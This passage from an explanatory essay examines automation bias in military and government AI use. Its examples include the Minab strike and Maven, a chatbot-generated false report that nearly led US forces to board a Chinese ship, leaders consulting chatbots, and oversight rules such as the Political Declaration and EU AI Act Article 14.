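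United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". They found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, though Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that their report is not binding. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Both judgements are about whether the United States checked properly, so they would apply equally to an officer who trusted Maven too much and to one who followed a bad procedure.

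After the strike, Palantir gave Maven the ability to re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some. The feature will help only if staff keep doing their own checks. Suppose 20 targets rest on outdated data, staff working alone would find 10 of them, and the software flags 8. If staff check the other 12 as carefully as before, they will find 6 more, for a total of 14. If they check only what the software flags, they will find 8, two fewer than without the software.

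### The false report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that a false intelligence report had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese cargo ship during the war with Iran. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon issued no official statement on the episode, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

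The analyst who wrote the report worked for a special operations command and had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format and sent it out. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

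U.S. commanders nearly had a Chinese ship boarded because they trusted an analyst who had trusted a chatbot. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the analyst's report looked like any other, and military aircraft were already in the air and boarding teams were getting ready. Officials then examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had produced its contents and called off the operation. Keating points out that CNN did not explain exactly how they found the error. They may have found it through a routine check done before every boarding, or because one of them happened to be suspicious, but only a routine check could be relied on to catch the next mistake.

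Keating calls the episode an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, if the analyst could have checked the manifest without the chatbot. It fits the commanders less well, because nothing in these accounts suggests they knew a chatbot was involved. They may have trusted the report because it came from a colleague in the usual format.

Confirmation bias may also have contributed. The United States was at war over its vow to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons, so commanders might have been looking for a shipment of nuclear components. But they might not have questioned a report of tractor parts any more closely, since it would have given them no reason to act. The wording of the analyst's question to the chatbot would be better evidence of this bias. "What is this ship carrying?" and "Could this cargo be for a nuclear weapons programme?" invite different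 answers, and CNN's sources did not say which kind of question the analyst asked.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs wargames at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to feel confident and harder to see where the information came from. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before and that the military had no common standard for catching them. A simple rule could require every report to state which findings came from a chatbot and whether a person has checked them against the original documents. With that rule, the commanders would have known to ask for the manifest before sending any aircraft.

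### Politicians who consult chatbots

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri in 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. For example, he asked what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. Asking for the opposite view is a sensible defence against confirmation bias, provided that he takes unwelcome answers seriously. Asking for a second opinion also implies that he had already formed his own, as in the judgement-first experiments. But he was describing his own habits, and he did not name a decision that a chatbot had changed.

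The South Korean case involves an actual crisis but offers even less evidence of influence. A senior official in the presidential security service reportedly queried ChatGPT about martial law shortly before President Yoon Suk Yeol declared it in December 2024. The official had no authority to declare martial law, and there is no sign that Yoon saw the answers. The official may have just heard about the plan and looked it up without intending to advise anyone. If the reported timing is accurate, the queries are better evidence that the official knew about the plan than that ChatGPT affected the decision.

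Records of leaders' conversations with AI would help, and they sometimes become public. In 2025, New Scientist used a freedom of information request to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The records include his questions and the answers, which is more than anyone has published about Kristersson's use of AI. But they do not show what Kyle thought beforehand, so it is impossible to tell from them whether ChatGPT changed his mind or agreed with him.

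No published case clearly shows that a chatbot changed a head of government's decision in a crisis. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because governments keep crisis deliberations secret and a leader who acted on a chatbot's advice would have good reason not to mention it. The case of the Chinese ship also suggests that a chatbot's conclusion could reach a leader in an ordinary intelligence briefing without anyone in the room knowing that it came from a chatbot.

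A cabinet office could record the leader's view before each AI consultation, as experimenters do, and save the full exchange and the decision. Over a few dozen decisions, these records would show how often leaders changed their minds and whether they did so mainly when the advice suited them. Starting with routine decisions would be wise, because people are unlikely to keep such records during a missile alarm unless they are already used to it.

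### Rules that mention automation bias

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration calls on states to train the people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand what a system can and cannot do and make judgements that fit the context. It explicitly mentions automation bias as a risk that this training should reduce.

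The declaration is not legally binding and created no body to inspect what states do, so the public knows little about compliance. The Minab inquiry provides some evidence, since staff who expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence had evidently misunderstood what it would do. The training is supposed to prevent such misunderstandings. The United States may still have trained these staff, because people can forget or disregard training, particularly when their commanders want 1,000 targets.

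Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers civilian systems that the law classes as high-risk, including some that governments use to decide on benefits or asylum. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or override its output. The duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect, so there is no record of compliance.

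The Act also excludes AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In Sweden, Article 14 would therefore protect an official who uses a high-risk system to decide on benefits, but not a general who reads a missile warning from a military AI system.

Both texts rely heavily on awareness, but explaining automation bias to Skitka's students reduced only their commission errors. If soldiers respond the same way, a well-trained officer might question a target that Maven recommends and still fail to notice that the system has given no warning about the age of the data.
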